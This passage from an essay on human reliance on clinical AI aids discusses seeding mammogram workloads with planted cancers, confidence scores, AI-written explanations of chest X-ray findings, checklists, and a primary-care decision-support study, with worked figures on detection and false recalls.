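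Airports already insert fake images of threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners can find them. This is only a partial precedent for seeded mammograms, which would have to test whether a reader can find a cancer after the software has given her a reason to stop looking. Evidence that the airport method improves detection would not show whether it also corrects misplaced trust in an aid.

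The ImageChecker follow-up suggests that planted errors alone may teach little, since some readers did not notice that the tool was missing more cancers than before. A case with a planted error would need to end with a message that identifies the film as a test and shows the reader the cancer.

**Frequency.** Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 cases a year with an aid that leaves 1,000 of them unmarked, and four of the unmarked cases contain a cancer. The table shows how adding cases with unmarked cancers would change what she sees.

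| Seeded cases | Unmarked cases with a cancer | Share | Added to workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% | – |
| One a month | 16 of 1,012 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| One a week | 56 of 1,052 | 5.3% | 1.0% |

Even one seeded case a month would make unmarked films seem four times as likely to contain a cancer as they are. If she forgot that most of the cancers in those films were planted, she would distrust the aid too much. The clinic could prevent this by giving her the real figures alongside the feedback.

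More caution would also lead the radiologist to recall more healthy women. If seeding made her read unmarked films as though she had no aid, and the recall rates from the ImageChecker follow-up held in her clinic, she would find about one more cancer a year and recall about 60 more healthy women. Readers usually recall fewer women in a clinic than in a test, so the real numbers would probably be smaller, but finding more cancers would still mean more false recalls.

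**Deception.** Readers would have to know that the clinic plants cases, but not which ones. The clinic could use old films of real cancers that the current software fails to mark, so it would not have to invent the software's output. It would have to make these look like new cases, with a plausible history and earlier mammograms, or readers would learn to recognise the tests. It would also need to remove each planted case from the system before anyone sent out a recall letter or discussed the finding at a meeting.

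One extra case a week adds little to a workload of 5,000 a year, but somebody has to choose the films, test them on each new version of the software and explain the answers. In return, the clinic could estimate how often a radiologist catches cancers that the software misses, which ordinary work rarely reveals. If she found 30 of 50 planted cancers, the estimate would be between about 46 and 74 per cent. Staff might accept this more readily if the clinic used the results for learning and not to rank people.

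### Help at the moment of decision

With a confidence score, the user does not need to remember a rule, because the score shows how likely the system is to be right about the case in front of her. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 40 of them are among the 200 outputs with a low score. A user who checked only those 200 would miss the other ten errors, which are 1.25 per cent of the remaining 800 outputs. In the earlier example, a full check was worthwhile above 0.625 per cent, so the outputs with a high score are worth checking too.

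Experiments with showing users confidence information have had mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues cite one in which people predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level, and did better when they saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own. The medical students and graduates who labelled doctors' notes did not noticeably respond to flags marking the software's uncertain suggestions. In the betting game, people stopped making good use of confidence scores after a few high-confidence errors. Users therefore also need an informal model of the score, including the kinds of case in which a high score is wrong.

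Written explanations can also signal confidence, whether or not their designers intend this. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's findings on 80 chest X-rays each. All had trained in reading chest X-rays, but none were radiologists. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Each finding came with a written explanation, a saliency map, both or neither. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, so they expressed certainty and doubt in the same language doctors use with each other.

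Written explanations alone led participants to rely on the AI too much. Adding a saliency map reduced this problem, and the combination was the most useful of the explanations tested. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Highly rated explanations helped participants when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, but its explanation was so poor that it helped participants notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with it.

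Participants could have learned to judge the AI's findings by the quality of its explanations only if poor explanations usually came with wrong findings. The study measured how explanation quality affected decisions about single films, but did not test whether participants then formed better rules about the AI's errors.

A checklist works differently, because it makes users take a step they might otherwise skip. None of these experiments tested one. The closest equivalent was the recommendations in Mozannar and colleagues' study, which reminded people of a rule whenever it applied. In the traffic light task, the recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, people who got the recommendations but not the lessons scored 5 points lower and took 6 seconds longer per question than people who got neither, although the drop in accuracy was not significant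 after correction.

Recommendations about when to use the AI may also have led people to think less about the images and rely less on their own judgement. In the traffic-light task, people given both lessons and recommendations chose the AI's answer for 66.5 per cent of images, compared with 25.5 per cent for people given only lessons. The group given both was 79.9 per cent accurate, close to the AI's own 79 per cent.

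For mammogram readers, Alberdi and colleagues suggested a simple procedure for giving an unmarked film roughly the right weight. They thought that ignoring the lack of a prompt altogether might be psychologically impossible, and also a mistake, since the lack of a prompt carries some information. They did not spell out the procedure, but the trial's figures show what it might involve. The ImageChecker left unmarked about 20 per cent of normal cases and perhaps 8 per cent of cancers. The lack of a prompt should therefore multiply the odds of cancer by 0.08/0.20, or 0.4. A reader who had given a suspicious shadow a 10 per cent chance of being cancer should lower this to about 4 per cent, which may still be high enough to recall the woman.

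A reader should give less weight to a missing prompt when she is judging a faint shadow, because the tool tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. If it left 20 per cent of both faint cancers and normal cases unmarked, the lack of a mark would not help her judge whether a faint shadow was cancer. A useful checklist might therefore have her record her opinion of the shadow before she looks at the prompts, and then note whether the tool often misses that kind of abnormality.

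If these questions took 20 seconds per case, answering them for all 1,000 unmarked cases would add about five and a half hours to her year. She might also start ticking the boxes without thinking. Asking the questions only when she has already noticed something suspicious would reduce both problems, but it would not help her find a cancer she had overlooked.

### Effects after weeks of use

The experiments with descriptions and lessons each took place in a single short session, mostly with people who had no professional stake in the result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered a longer period of ordinary clinical work, but it measured whether clinicians made fewer mistakes themselves, not whether they learned where the tool fails. Some of the clinicians used AI Consult, which reviews their work and gives a red, yellow or green response. Their rate of common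 mistakes before any alert appeared fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the course of the study. Among clinicians without the tool, the rate stayed at 45 to 50 per cent.

This suggests that repeated feedback during normal work can change what clinicians do over weeks, even before the software prompts them. However, they were learning about their own mistakes. They may also have learned what the tool tends to flag, which could have taught them a bad habit where its alerts were wrong. To learn about the tool's errors, they would have needed someone to tell them which alerts were mistaken and which problems it had missed.

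Despite the feedback, the clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved did so even more often towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool. A hospital that added descriptions or seeded cases to the same software might have trouble reaching these clinicians too.
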